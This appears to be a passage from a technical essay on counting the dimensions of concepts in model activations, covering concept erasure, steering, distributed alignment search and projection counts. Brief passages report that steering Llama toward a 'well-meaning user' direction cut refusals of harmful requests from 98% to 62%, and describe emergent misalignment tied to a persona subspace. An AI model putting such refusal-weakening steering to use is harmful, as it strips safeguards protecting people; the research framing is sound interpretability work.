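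For a yes-or-no label, an edit only has to remove the difference between two averages, which is a single vector, δ. A least-squares probe generally uses a different direction, w = C⁻¹δ, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot, because variation unrelated to the label makes those directions noisier.

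For centred activations, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Edited activation | Difference between class averages afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | x − w(w·x)/(w·w) | Not zero, unless w and δ are parallel |
| Mean projection | x − δ(δ·x)/(δ·δ) | Zero |
| LEACE | x − δ(w·x)/(w·δ) | Zero |

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, measures the concept along w but subtracts it along δ. It makes the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared distance, of any linear edit that equalises the averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced mean projection. On GloVe vectors, it guarded gender with one projection, whereas INLP needed 10 to 15. INLP improved some measures of the vectors' quality more than mean projection did, but adding random projections after mean projection produced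 the same improvements. The later rounds of INLP therefore seem to act largely like removing random directions.

The difference is larger for labels with many classes. *LEACE* describes a test on BERT with 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Making the 18 class averages equal requires removing at most 17 directions, and LEACE removed 17. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by guessing.

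### What a guarding rank of one leaves open

These results do not show that gender is one-dimensional, because removing one direction can hide any yes-or-no label from linear predictors, even one determined by the majority of nine features. After RLACE removed one direction from GloVe, nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender more than 90% of the time.

Hiding a concept from nonlinear predictors may require removing more directions. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) first uses a form of LEACE to remove what linear predictors can use, then learns a projection to hide the concept from nonlinear ones. The researcher chooses how many dimensions this projection keeps (its rank). A lower rank removes more of the concept but also more of everything else.

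*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUC after the groups' averages match, because AUC depends on how examples rank. Suppose every refusal scores 0, while 90% of the other answers score −1 and 10% score 9. Both groups average 0, but a randomly chosen refusal outranks a randomly chosen other answer 90% of the time. A researcher who measures guarding by AUC may therefore need to remove more directions than the theorem suggests.

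Requiring that no information about a concept remain causes a different problem, because it can count directions that don't encode the concept. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, give an example in which one direction encodes whether a verb is singular or plural and another encodes which verb it is. If "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural, the verb's identity reveals its number. Removing all information about number then requires deleting both directions, although only one encodes it. Guerner and colleagues instead measure information as if the part of the activation that encodes the concept varied independently of the rest. By that measure, the single direction that LEACE found for verb number in English contained a large share of the information about number.

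### A one-dimensional concept with an erasure count of two

Jin and colleagues construct a case in which the erasure count is too high. Let S and N be independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. (The letter S stood for the covariance matrix in an earlier section, but here it is the concept.) The label is the sign of S, and the activation vector has two coordinates:

X = (S + aN, N)

If a is zero, the coordinates are S and N. Any other value of a mixes some of the noise into the first coordinate. This is a shear, which slants a square into a parallelogram. It loses no information, because subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first undoes it.

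The sufficient linear dimension is one for every a, because the direction (1, −a) gives (S + aN) − aN = S. The guarding rank is also one, because the class averages differ only in the first coordinate, and setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, N), which is independent of the label. LEACE also works in one step and leaves (aN, N).

INLP behaves differently. The best least-squares probe uses w = (1, −a), because these weights cancel the noise. Deleting that direction leaves only the perpendicular one, (a, 1), along which the activation's value is proportional to

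a(S + aN) + N = aS + (1 + a²)N

If a is zero, this is pure noise and the procedure stops after one round. Otherwise it still contains S, so a second probe succeeds. Deleting that probe's direction removes the second of the two dimensions, so the count is two. Jin and colleagues prove that the result also holds for ridge probes with any finite penalty.

The second probe is much weaker than the first. It predicts the label with an R squared of

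(2/π) · a² / (a² + (1 + a²)²)

The second probe's R squared is highest at a = 1, where it is about 13%, compared with 64% for the first probe. The second probe would still classify about 65% of examples correctly there. At a = 0.1 its R squared is 0.6%, which a test on limited data would easily miss, although the exact number of dimensions is still two.

For a yes-or-no label with unlimited data and least-squares probes, a general rule gives the count. After k rounds, INLP has removed the span of C⁻¹δ, C⁻²δ, …, C⁻ᵏδ, and it stops once this span contains δ. Therefore:

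**The erasure count equals the number of different variances among the principal components along which the class averages differ.**

The sheared example has two such variances, so the count is two. In a 4,096-dimensional cloud whose principal components all have different variances, the count is 4,096 if the averages differ along every component. This holds even if the label is just the sign of the coordinate along one direction. In practice, noise and the stopping rule end the process much earlier, but the count still depends heavily on how variance is distributed across the cloud.

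Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so the dimension count is one for every yes-or-no label whose class averages differ. Whitening can greatly increase a projection count, but it makes the dimension count stable. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that the whole procedure gives equivalent results in any linear coordinates if the researcher converts the measure of length, the probe and its penalty along with the activations. However, they don't regard the covariance as the one correct measure of length. A whitened count of one is also uninformative about the concept, because a label set by the majority of nine features would have the same count.

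### Erasure counts in finite samples

Jin and colleagues then tested whether the effect still appears with ordinary training and a practical stopping rule. They followed the video study's published procedure, in which the label is an angle and each probe predicts its sine and cosine, so each round removes two directions. The artificial activations had four coordinates. Two were the sine and cosine, each with *a* times a noise value added, and the other two were the noise values themselves. The sufficient linear dimension was two throughout. A round counted only if the probe had an R squared of at least 0.1 and an average error of at most 80 degrees on held-out data.

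With 4,000 examples and no shear, all 20 runs stopped after one round. At each of five shears from a = 0.5 to a = 2, all 20 runs completed at least two rounds. A shear of a = 0.25 made no difference compared with no shear, as expected with a fixed threshold.

At a = 1 the runs averaged 5.75 rounds, and the average might have been higher without the limit of eight, which two runs reached. Counting two directions per round would give 11.5 dimensions in a four-dimensional space. The count can exceed four because the published procedure doesn't force new directions to be perpendicular to those it has already removed, so a round may alter the remaining information without deleting it.

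Sample size also changed the count. With 1,000 examples, only 15 of 20 runs at a = 1 completed a second round. With 500 examples, 9 of 20 runs completed a second round even without shear.

Small samples can also make a one-step edit look incomplete. In another test, a single coordinate out of 1,024 determined the label, and Jin and colleagues estimated δ from a sample before removing it. A new probe then reached an AUC of 0.88 when δ was estimated from 100 examples and 0.57 with 8,000, compared with 0.50 after removing the true direction. A probe that still works after one removal is therefore evidence of a second concept direction only after the researcher has ruled out estimation error. The new probe also needs its own data, because removing δ makes the class averages equal on the sample used to estimate it.

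### Erasure in a video model

Jin and colleagues ran a test on real activations from V-JEPA2, a video model with 1,024 coordinates per activation vector in the version they studied. The label was whether a hand in an image was touching something. They stretched the activations by different amounts along different directions, which preserves all the information, and ran the same erasure procedure on the original and stretched versions.

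Before any erasure, probes reached an AUC of 0.822 on both the original activations and a version stretched by factors that differed by up to ten. After ten rounds of erasure, new probes averaged 0.665 on the original activations and 0.776 on the stretched ones, with the stretched version scoring higher in all 25 comparisons. Rotating the activations made no difference, and neither did stretching them when the erasure procedure measured length with the full, unadjusted covariance. Standardising each coordinate after the stretch did not remove the effect. Jin and colleagues present these results as a stress test, not as an estimate of how many dimensions encode contact.

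Much of the earlier work remains valid, in their view. INLP can still prevent linear predictors from recovering a label in the coordinates where the researcher applies it, and one-step methods retain their proven guarantees. The video study's findings about which layers contain physical information, how individual units respond and how steering changes the model don't depend on the count. Only the inference from the number of rounds to an intrinsic dimension fails. A count can still describe a procedure if the report gives the measure of length, the type of probe and its penalty, the sample and the stopping rule.

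### Gender in GPT-2

The difference between w and δ also explains why two ways of choosing a direction to remove gave different results on GPT-2, an early language model. In an informal experiment, a researcher trained a classifier to distinguish sentences about men from sentences about women, using activations from the middle of the network. Removing the classifier's direction lowered the accuracy of a new classifier only from 95% to 90%, and barely changed the text that GPT-2 wrote. The researcher had to remove more than five directions before the model's use of gender got worse. But RLACE found a single direction whose removal lowered accuracy to about 50% and sometimes made the model write "she" where "he" was more appropriate.

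Gender can appear to occupy both many dimensions and one because the two counts measure different things. The first reflects how INLP removes directions from the cloud of points one after another, and the second is the number of directions that separate the class averages. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain the geometry for support vector machines, the classifiers that INLP often uses. A support vector machine finds the widest gap between two classes, so the points at their edges determine its direction. The many interior points largely determine the averages but may have no influence on that direction.

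In GPT-2, the cosine of the angle between the classifier's direction and the RLACE direction was about 0.6. If the RLACE direction was close to δ, removing the classifier's direction left 80% of the distance between the class averages, since √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. Later layers could still use that difference. Removing δ makes the class averages equal, so any weighted sum that a later layer computes has the same average for both classes.

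This explains why the single direction had a larger effect, but it doesn't show whether that effect was specific to gender. Activations often vary a lot along δ, so removing it may disturb other information. In a smaller model, GPT-Neo-125M, RLACE found a direction with extremely large activations, and removing it harmed the model's writing on all subjects.

### Days of the week on a circle

A yes-or-no label can hide a concept's shape, because the averages of its two classes differ along at most one direction. Concepts with more values can have a more complex shape. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. The circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a linear span of 2. The activations also vary in intensity, which changes the circle's radius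 and turns it into something like a cone, with an intrinsic dimension of 2 and a span of 3.

Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. By this standard, latitude and longitude could be two separate one-dimensional features. A circle can't be split this way because each coordinate limits the possible values of the other. Real activations meet the definition only approximately, so the researchers score how closely each feature meets it.

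To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside that plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried positions throughout the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, so a clear geometric representation doesn't guarantee that a model can use it for a given task.

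The choice of labels can change how many directions LEACE removes, even though the circle stays the same. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on the circle and equally common. If each day is its own class, the class averages span a plane, and LEACE removes two directions. If the label is "weekend", LEACE removes only the direction that points midway between Saturday and Sunday. The seven days still have different positions along the remaining direction, so a nonlinear predictor can identify the weekend perfectly. The guarding rank of "weekend" is therefore one for linear predictors and two for unrestricted ones.

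### Character counts on a bent curve

A curve can also bend through more than two dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance among the averages, so the linear span is about 6 if one ignores the remaining 5%. A linear probe can still predict the count well, with an R squared of 0.985, because the curve advances steadily in one direction while it bends in the others.

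Interventions suggest that the model uses these six dimensions. Deleting them greatly increased the model's errors only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt where the current line had 42 characters, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Doing this only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

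The curve probably bends because this keeps nearby counts similar and distant ones distinct using only a few dimensions. On a straight line, counts such as 41 and 45 would be hard to tell apart unless the line were very long. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them clearly but take up 150 dimensions. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that a small model trained to break lines forms a similar one-dimensional curve. Deleting the subspace that contains this curve has no effect early in training, but does more and more harm as the curve takes shape.

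The number of directions an erasure method removes here depends on how the researcher codes the count. If the label is a single number, the cross-covariance has rank one, and removing one direction stops linear regression from predicting the count. Most of the curve's bends remain, and a nonlinear predictor could use them to recover it. If each count is a separate class, the method may have to remove up to 149 directions, although about six account for most of the differences between the class averages.

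## Counting dimensions by intervention, with factual correctness as the case

A probe can show that activations contain information about a label, but later layers may not use that information. Suppose two coordinates of an activation vector always hold the same signal, and the next layer has a nonzero weight only on the first. A probe can predict the signal equally well from either coordinate, yet changing the second has no effect on the network's output. We therefore can't learn from the probe's predictions which coordinate the network uses. To find out, researchers intervene by changing the activations and observing what the model does.

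A direction that predicts a behaviour well may control it only partly. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map that compresses a language model's activations into 128 numbers describing its user. One direction in this space runs from hostile to well-meaning users. In Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt's position along this direction predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.94. Pushing the activations towards the well-meaning end lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Random pushes of the same length did much less, so the direction does influence refusal.

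The best activations for prediction may also be poor for control. Probes did slightly better on the raw activations than on the 128 numbers. But when Holmov and colleagues tried to change Llama's representation of its user, pushes based on raw activations changed 21% of its answers, compared with 78% for equally long pushes through the learned space.

### Steering

Pushing activations in this way is called steering. The researcher adds a vector αv to the activations while the model runs, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. For a small push, an output score changes by about α(g·v), where g is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Only the part of v along g matters, so many vectors have about the same effect on the score.

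Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this argument to all output scores at once. If no score responds to some direction, adding any amount of that direction to v leaves the output unchanged, to a first approximation, so we can't tell from the output which vector represents the concept. Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. They found little difference between the effects of v and of v plus a random perpendicular vector, but the difference would also be small if neither vector had much effect. In one case, two sentiment vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions gave similar results, which suggests that neither had a strong effect.

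In an informal experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activation vectors have 2,048 coordinates, a researcher started with a steering vector that made the model answer in computer code. The researcher then used an optimizer to search for another vector that was perpendicular to the first but produced similar activations eight layers later. Repeating the search, with each new vector kept perpendicular to all the earlier ones, yielded more than 800 vectors that made the model write code.

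It would be wrong to conclude that the concept of code has 800 dimensions. Suppose the model writes code whenever a push moves its activations at least a distance c along a single direction u. By Pythagoras' theorem, n perpendicular vectors of length L can all do this as long as

n · (c/L)² ≤ 1

The original vector had length 7, and the later ones had length about 20. With L = 20, a single direction could account for 800 vectors if c were 0.7 or less.

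This simple explanation is probably incomplete. It implies that an average of the vectors should also produce code, because the average still moves the activations by c along u. But the average of the first 20 produced a refusal, although averages worked again after rescaling to the original length. The explanation also implies that about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 would produce code. In a follow-up test, the coding vectors led to very similar activations eight layers later, whereas random vectors did not. The layers in between are nonlinear, so they can map many perpendicular pushes to nearly the same result. Under either explanation, 800 is the number of perpendicular pushes that have a similar effect, and it depends on the maximum length allowed. When the researcher shortened some of them to a length of 7, they stopped working.

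### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces part of one activation vector with the same part of another. A researcher first chooses a variable that the model might use, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and collects pairs of inputs that differ in it. The method then has four steps:

1. Run the model on both inputs and save their activation vectors, b for the "base" input and s for the "source".
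2. Choose a subspace with r dimensions. (Most papers call this number k, which is the projection count here.)
3. Replace the part of b inside the subspace with the corresponding part of s, and leave the rest of b unchanged.
4. Run the remaining layers on the edited vector and check whether the output changes as it should if the variable had changed.

If the columns of a matrix R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the edited vector is

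b + RRᵀ(s − b)

For example, if b = (3, 5), s = (−2, 1) and the subspace is the first axis, the edited vector is (−2, 5). Swapping the values of individual neurons is the special case in which the subspace lies along coordinate axes (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). DAS instead learns R by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen, so that as many swaps as possible have the intended effect. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on new pairs that have this effect.

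To count dimensions, the researcher repeats the search for several values of r. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) also describes a variant that learns r during training. Either way, the number of dimensions means little without the success rate. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used such a variant to look for the carry digit in arithmetic problems. In one version of the model, the learned subspace had 2,137 of 4,096 dimensions, but swapping it produced the expected answer to only 1.6% of new problems, so it would be a mistake to say that the carry has 2,137 dimensions.

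There may also be no obvious point at which to stop adding dimensions. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related swap in Llama-3.1 70B, using a subspace found by a different method. The effect kept growing as the subspace increased from 64 to 2,048 dimensions, and it was always larger than for random subspaces of the same size. Any count from this experiment would depend on how large an effect the researcher requires.

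A successful swap also doesn't prove that the model normally uses the subspace. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) warns that the search may have been flexible enough to find a subspace that works. The paper therefore reports only the success beyond what random subspaces achieve, and tests whether a subspace learned on one type of problem also works on another.

### Five dimension counts for factual correctness

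Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, applied most of these methods to a single concept, the factual correctness of an answer. They studied 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each paired with a correct and an incorrect answer. The researchers gave each model a question followed by one of the two answers and saved the activation vector of the last token. Probes predicted from this vector whether the answer was correct, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.97.

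The study contains five numbers that one could call the dimension of correctness:

| Measurement | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levina–Bickel estimate for all answers together, at the best layer | 11 | 8 to 12 |
| Components with the highest AUC in partial least squares | 11 | 2 to 8 |
| Subspace dimensions with the highest AUC in DAS | 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Directions whose removal by RLACE reduces a probe to chance | 5 | 1 |
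| Rounds of INLP before a probe falls to chance | 5 | more than 32 |

Cho and colleagues attribute the Levina–Bickel estimate to the cloud of answers rather than to correctness, and they don't treat the two erasure results as dimension counts. They conclude that correctness occupies two to eight dimensions and that at most five of these carry its causal effect. Both conclusions depend on where a performance curve peaks. Here are the curves for two of the models, as AUCs:

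| Model and method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, partial least squares | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.672 | 0.621 |
| GPT-2, DAS | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2-7B, partial least squares | 0.828 | 0.882 | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.876 | 0.843 |
| Qwen2-7B, DAS | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.894 |

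### Partial least squares components as steps towards one direction

Partial least squares (PLS) chooses directions using the labels. The first component is the direction along which the activations have the greatest covariance with the label. For a yes-or-no label, this direction is δ, the difference between the two class averages. Each later component has the greatest covariance with whatever the earlier ones haven't explained.

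A linear predictor uses a single direction, however many components it is built from. Adding components only allows that direction to change, so using several components does not necessarily mean that the label depends on several directions.

Lu, Goodhill and Hu (2026), in *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation*, describe how it changes. With j components, PLS chooses the direction that best fits the training data among all combinations of

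δ, Cδ, C²δ, …, Cʲ⁻¹δ

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is equivalent to taking j steps of conjugate gradients, a standard method for solving linear equations, and the final solution is the least-squares direction C⁻¹δ. The number of components is therefore the number of steps towards one direction.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates, the class averages differ by 1 in each, and the standard deviation within each class is 1 in the first coordinate and 3 in the second. If both classes are Gaussian, the first PLS component, (1, 1), gives an AUC of 0.67. Adding a second component lets PLS reach the best direction, (1, 1/9), which gives less weight to the noisier coordinate and raises the AUC to 0.77. PLS needs two components even though the single direction (1, 1/9) captures all the information the activations contain about the label.

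With unlimited data, the number of steps equals INLP's erasure count, by the rule in the previous section. Whitening reduces both counts to one.

The same reasoning applies to correctness if correct and incorrect answers form Gaussian clouds with the same covariance. The log-odds that an answer is correct are then a linear function of its activations, so the sufficient linear dimension is one. Evidence from Cho and colleagues suggests this is close to the truth. A rule that compares an answer's distances to the two class averages did about as well as a trained probe, and they write of PLS that "what the projection supplies is the orientation, not the decision rule". On Qwen2-7B, allowing each class its own covariance raised the AUC only from 0.910 to 0.921, well within the variation between test folds, and using two or three centres per class made predictions worse.

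However, these comparisons were limited to an eight-component PLS subspace. PLS selects directions that covary with the label, so it tends to miss a direction along which the classes have the same average but different spreads. A single direction is the simplest explanation of the results, but they don't rule out further structure outside that subspace.

### Why more components can make predictions worse

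Cho and colleagues regard the decline after the peak as the most informative part of the curve. They argue that if correctness were spread over many directions, extra dimensions would do no harm. But when labels are limited, extra components can do harm however many directions encode the concept, because they let the predictor fit noise in the training data. Lu and colleagues note that when there are about as many coordinates as examples, the prediction error of PLS first falls and then rises as components are added. Krämer and Sugiyama (2010), in *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression*, show that PLS typically has more freedom to fit the data than its number of components suggests, because it also uses the labels to choose the components.

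Several results suggest that the decline comes from the fitting method:

- With 32 dimensions, GPT-2's AUC is 0.621 for PLS but 0.735 for DAS.
- The study's main probe used all 768 of GPT-2's coordinates, with a penalty on large weights, and reached an AUC of 0.80. Extra dimensions therefore need not hurt if the probe has a suitable penalty.
- The spread of GPT-2's PLS scores across test folds grew from 0.003 with one component to 0.034 with 32, as one would expect if the later components were fitting noise.
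- Lu and colleagues searched the same combinations of δ, Cδ and so on, but minimised an estimate of the error on new data instead of the training error. In their simulations, the error then rose only slightly as they added components.

The position of the peak isn't very stable either. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, the main analysis put it at 5 components and a second analysis put it at 12. Cho and colleagues consider the second result consistent with their range because 8 components scored almost as well as 12. That is fair, but the similar scores also show how flat the curve is near its peak. Repeating the sweep with different numbers of labelled answers would be a direct test. If the peak moved to a higher number of components as labels were added, its position would reflect the amount of data more than it reflects correctness.

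Linear discriminant analysis, which also produces a single direction, scored only 0.549 on GPT-2. A logistic probe uses one direction too and does much better, so the low score more likely arises because linear discriminant analysis estimates its direction badly when there are hundreds of coordinates and few examples. The paper attributes the score partly to the method's inability to represent several dimensions.

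### Does a peak in DAS limit the causal rank?

Cho and colleagues argue that DAS can show how many dimensions carry a causal effect, but steering and erasure can't. They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the effect, because DAS performed best with one to five dimensions in all five models they tested and was worse with 32 dimensions in four of them.

The main problem is that Cho and colleagues' version of DAS did not intervene on a language model. In standard DAS, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, the remaining layers process the edited activations. Cho and colleagues instead used stored activations and trained the subspace so that a swap would change a classifier's prediction. The curves show how well that classifier distinguished correct from incorrect answers, not how often a swap changed a language model's output, so we can't use them to determine how many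 dimensions the language model uses.

Even for the classifier, the peak does not limit the number of dimensions. A linear classifier responds only to its own weight direction, so swapping that one dimension changes its output as much as swapping the entire activation vector, however many dimensions the language model uses for correctness. The results are consistent with a single dimension, since the one-dimensional version came within 0.011 of the best AUC in every model.

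A decline at larger sizes doesn't show that the extra dimensions are unused either. If a three-dimensional subspace works perfectly, adding a fourth direction that later computation ignores gives a four-dimensional subspace that works equally well. As long as such directions exist, the best possible result can't get worse as the subspace grows. A decline must therefore come from the search, for example because it has more parameters to learn from the same number of examples.

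To measure causal rank, a researcher would need to run the swaps inside the language model and record how often the model's own output changes as expected. She could compare this rate with the rate from swapping the whole activation vector, and report the number of dimensions in the smallest subspace that achieves, say, 90% of the full effect on new questions. That number would be an upper limit on how many dimensions this effect needs. It wouldn't count every dimension the model uses, because other dimensions might hold copies of the same information.

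### Steering and erasure for correctness

In the steering experiment, Cho and colleagues intervened on Qwen2-7B by adding the probe's direction to its activations while it answered 617 new TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 61% with the strongest push towards incorrectness and 52% with the strongest push towards correctness, a difference of 9.1 percentage points before rounding. A random direction changed the error rate by 0.8 points, and a random direction perpendicular to the probe's changed it by 0.3.

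The effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points across the six steered models. It was smallest in Gemma-2-2B, where the perpendicular control changed the error rate by 4.5 points in the opposite direction. The paper subtracts the control from the effect and reports a specific effect of 7.3 points for this model, but most of that comes from the control. With 617 questions, the difference between two error rates has a standard error of up to about 2.8 points, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. The evidence is therefore weak for Gemma but much stronger for Qwen2-7B. In both cases, the experiment tested only one direction, so it can't show how many others would work.

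When RLACE removed the correctness direction, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models tested. For GPT-2 it fell from 0.766 to 0.482. After 32 rounds of INLP, the AUC was still between 0.58 and 0.75. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the RLACE result doesn't limit the number of dimensions, because the label is yes-or-no. The experiment shows only that the direction is necessary for a linear probe. Cho and colleagues conclude that it is necessary without that qualification, but they didn't check whether the models gave worse answers without it.

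The meaning of "correctness" also depends on the dataset. A probe trained on TruthfulQA had an average AUC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets of questions. On HaluEval, another collection of correct and incorrect answers, it scored between 0.18 and 0.47, mostly well below chance, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.08. Training on several datasets together raised the AUC on new ones to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five larger models. The datasets therefore share some of what the probes detect, but a count of dimensions from TruthfulQA alone can't be the dimension of correctness in general.

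The labels also describe answers that the researchers supplied, not ones the model chose. On a multiple-choice test with Qwen2-7B, the AUC was 0.957 for supplied answers but 0.688 for the model's own. A probe's success at recognising correct answers in the prompt may be weak evidence of how the model decides what to write.

### Random controls of the same size

A random direction or subspace is a useful control only if it's a fair match for the learned one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control with an important weakness. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. Nadaf identified a small subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that distinguishes reckless from cautious speakers, then removed it from the activations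 throughout this kind of training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the share at 27.5%.

The paper acknowledges that the random subspace matched the learned one in rank, layers and operation, but not in the share of the activations it carried. On average, four random dimensions out of 5,120 hold 0.08% of the total variance, however that variance is distributed, whereas a learned subspace may hold far more. In cloud C, for instance, deleting the concept direction removes half the variance, while deleting a random one removes about 0.02%. Later layers might react to losing half the variance whatever the deleted direction encoded.

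Other results make it unlikely that the removal simply broke the model. Its answers became more coherent, and adding the subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while a random vector of the same length produced none. But the removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so its effect may have been broader than preventing misalignment. Nadaf did not test a random subspace chosen to hold the same share of the activations, which would have been a better control.

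Random controls can also mislead in comparisons of subspace size. Jin and colleagues cite work by Rozanova and others showing that this can happen when the removed subspace is small compared with the activation space. For steering, one improvement is to draw the random vector from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, so that it mostly points in directions the model uses.

### The projection count missing from the study

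Cho and colleagues do not report how many random projections would predict correctness, and none of their five numbers can be used to infer it. For example, clouds A and C both have an intrinsic dimension of 4,096, and in both, one PLS component is enough to predict the concept, a swap needs one dimension, and erasure takes one round. Yet predicting the concept takes about 3,690 random projections in cloud A and 11 in cloud C.

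The difference comes from how the variance is distributed. A researcher could estimate the count for correctness with the covariance formula by using the stored activations to calculate the variance of each principal component and the share of the probe's predictions that comes from it.

The study suggests that the scaling of the coordinates would affect the projection count, at least for GPT-2. Distances to the two class averages gave an AUC of 0.47 on the raw activations, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated the distances. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised the AUC to 0.72. The same coordinates would dominate random projections of the raw activations, so the projection count for GPT-2 would probably be much higher without this rescaling. For Qwen2-7B, rescaling raised the AUC only from 0.833 to 0.842, so it might change the projection count less.

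## Why projection counts are read as dimensions, and which inferences hold

People read projection counts as dimensions partly because an influential paper called a very similar count the "intrinsic dimension". *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) counted how many random directions a network needs to learn a task. Those directions are in the space of the network's weights, whereas a projection count uses directions in the space of its activations.

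### The intrinsic dimension of a training problem

Li and colleagues begin with a toy problem that has 1,000 weights. Training must make the first hundred weights add up to 1, the next hundred add up to 2, and so on up to 10. These are ten conditions, so the solutions fill a flat set of 990 dimensions. They define the intrinsic dimension as the number of weights minus the dimension of the solution set, so it counts the conditions training must satisfy, which is 10 here.

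Nobody can write down the solution set of a real network, so they estimate the number by experiment:

1. Pick random starting weights θ₀ and a matrix P whose n columns are random directions.
2. Set the weights to θ₀ + Pz and train only z, which contains n numbers.
3. Increase n until the network reaches 90% of the performance of a normally trained one.

They chose 90% because the number of directions needed for full performance varied widely and was sometimes close to the total number of weights. The table gives some of their results. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and LeNet is a small convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels.

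| Task | Network | Weights | Directions for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, shuffled labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |

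The number of directions is useful for comparing how hard tasks are for a given type of network. Across 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the number of directions varied by only a third.

Li and colleagues' measure does not describe the data alone, however, and they distinguish it from the intrinsic dimension of a dataset. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves all the distances between images unchanged, so an estimator such as TwoNN gives the same answer before and after. But LeNet then needs 1,400 directions instead of 290, because the shuffling destroys the local patterns it relies on. Shuffling the labels leaves the images unchanged but raises the number of directions a fully connected network needs from 750 to 190,000. (The last figure is for performance on the training images, since nothing can predict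 random labels for new ones.)

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to language models pretrained on large amounts of text. When the task was to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, RoBERTa-Large needed 207 trained numbers to reach 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning, and the smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. On a larger set of paired questions, they needed 774 and 8,030. The number also fell as pretraining went on. Both models received the same sentences and labels, so the differences between them come from the models. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the number as the length of the description that a pretrained model still needs to do the task.

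### Where the two counts coincide

For a linear probe whose weights start at zero, Li and colleagues' number is exactly the projection count. Suppose training can only combine k random vectors, so that the probe's weights are b₁g₁ + … + bₖgₖ. Its prediction for an activation vector x is then

b₁(g₁·x) + … + bₖ(gₖ·x)

which is a linear prediction from k random projections. In cloud A, where every direction has the same variance, both numbers are about 3,690 for an R squared of 90%.

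If the probe starts with weights that already give an R squared of 80%, training has to remove only half of the remaining error, and 2,048 random directions are enough for that on average. The activations and the concept are the same, so the drop from 3,690 to 2,048 is entirely due to the better starting point.

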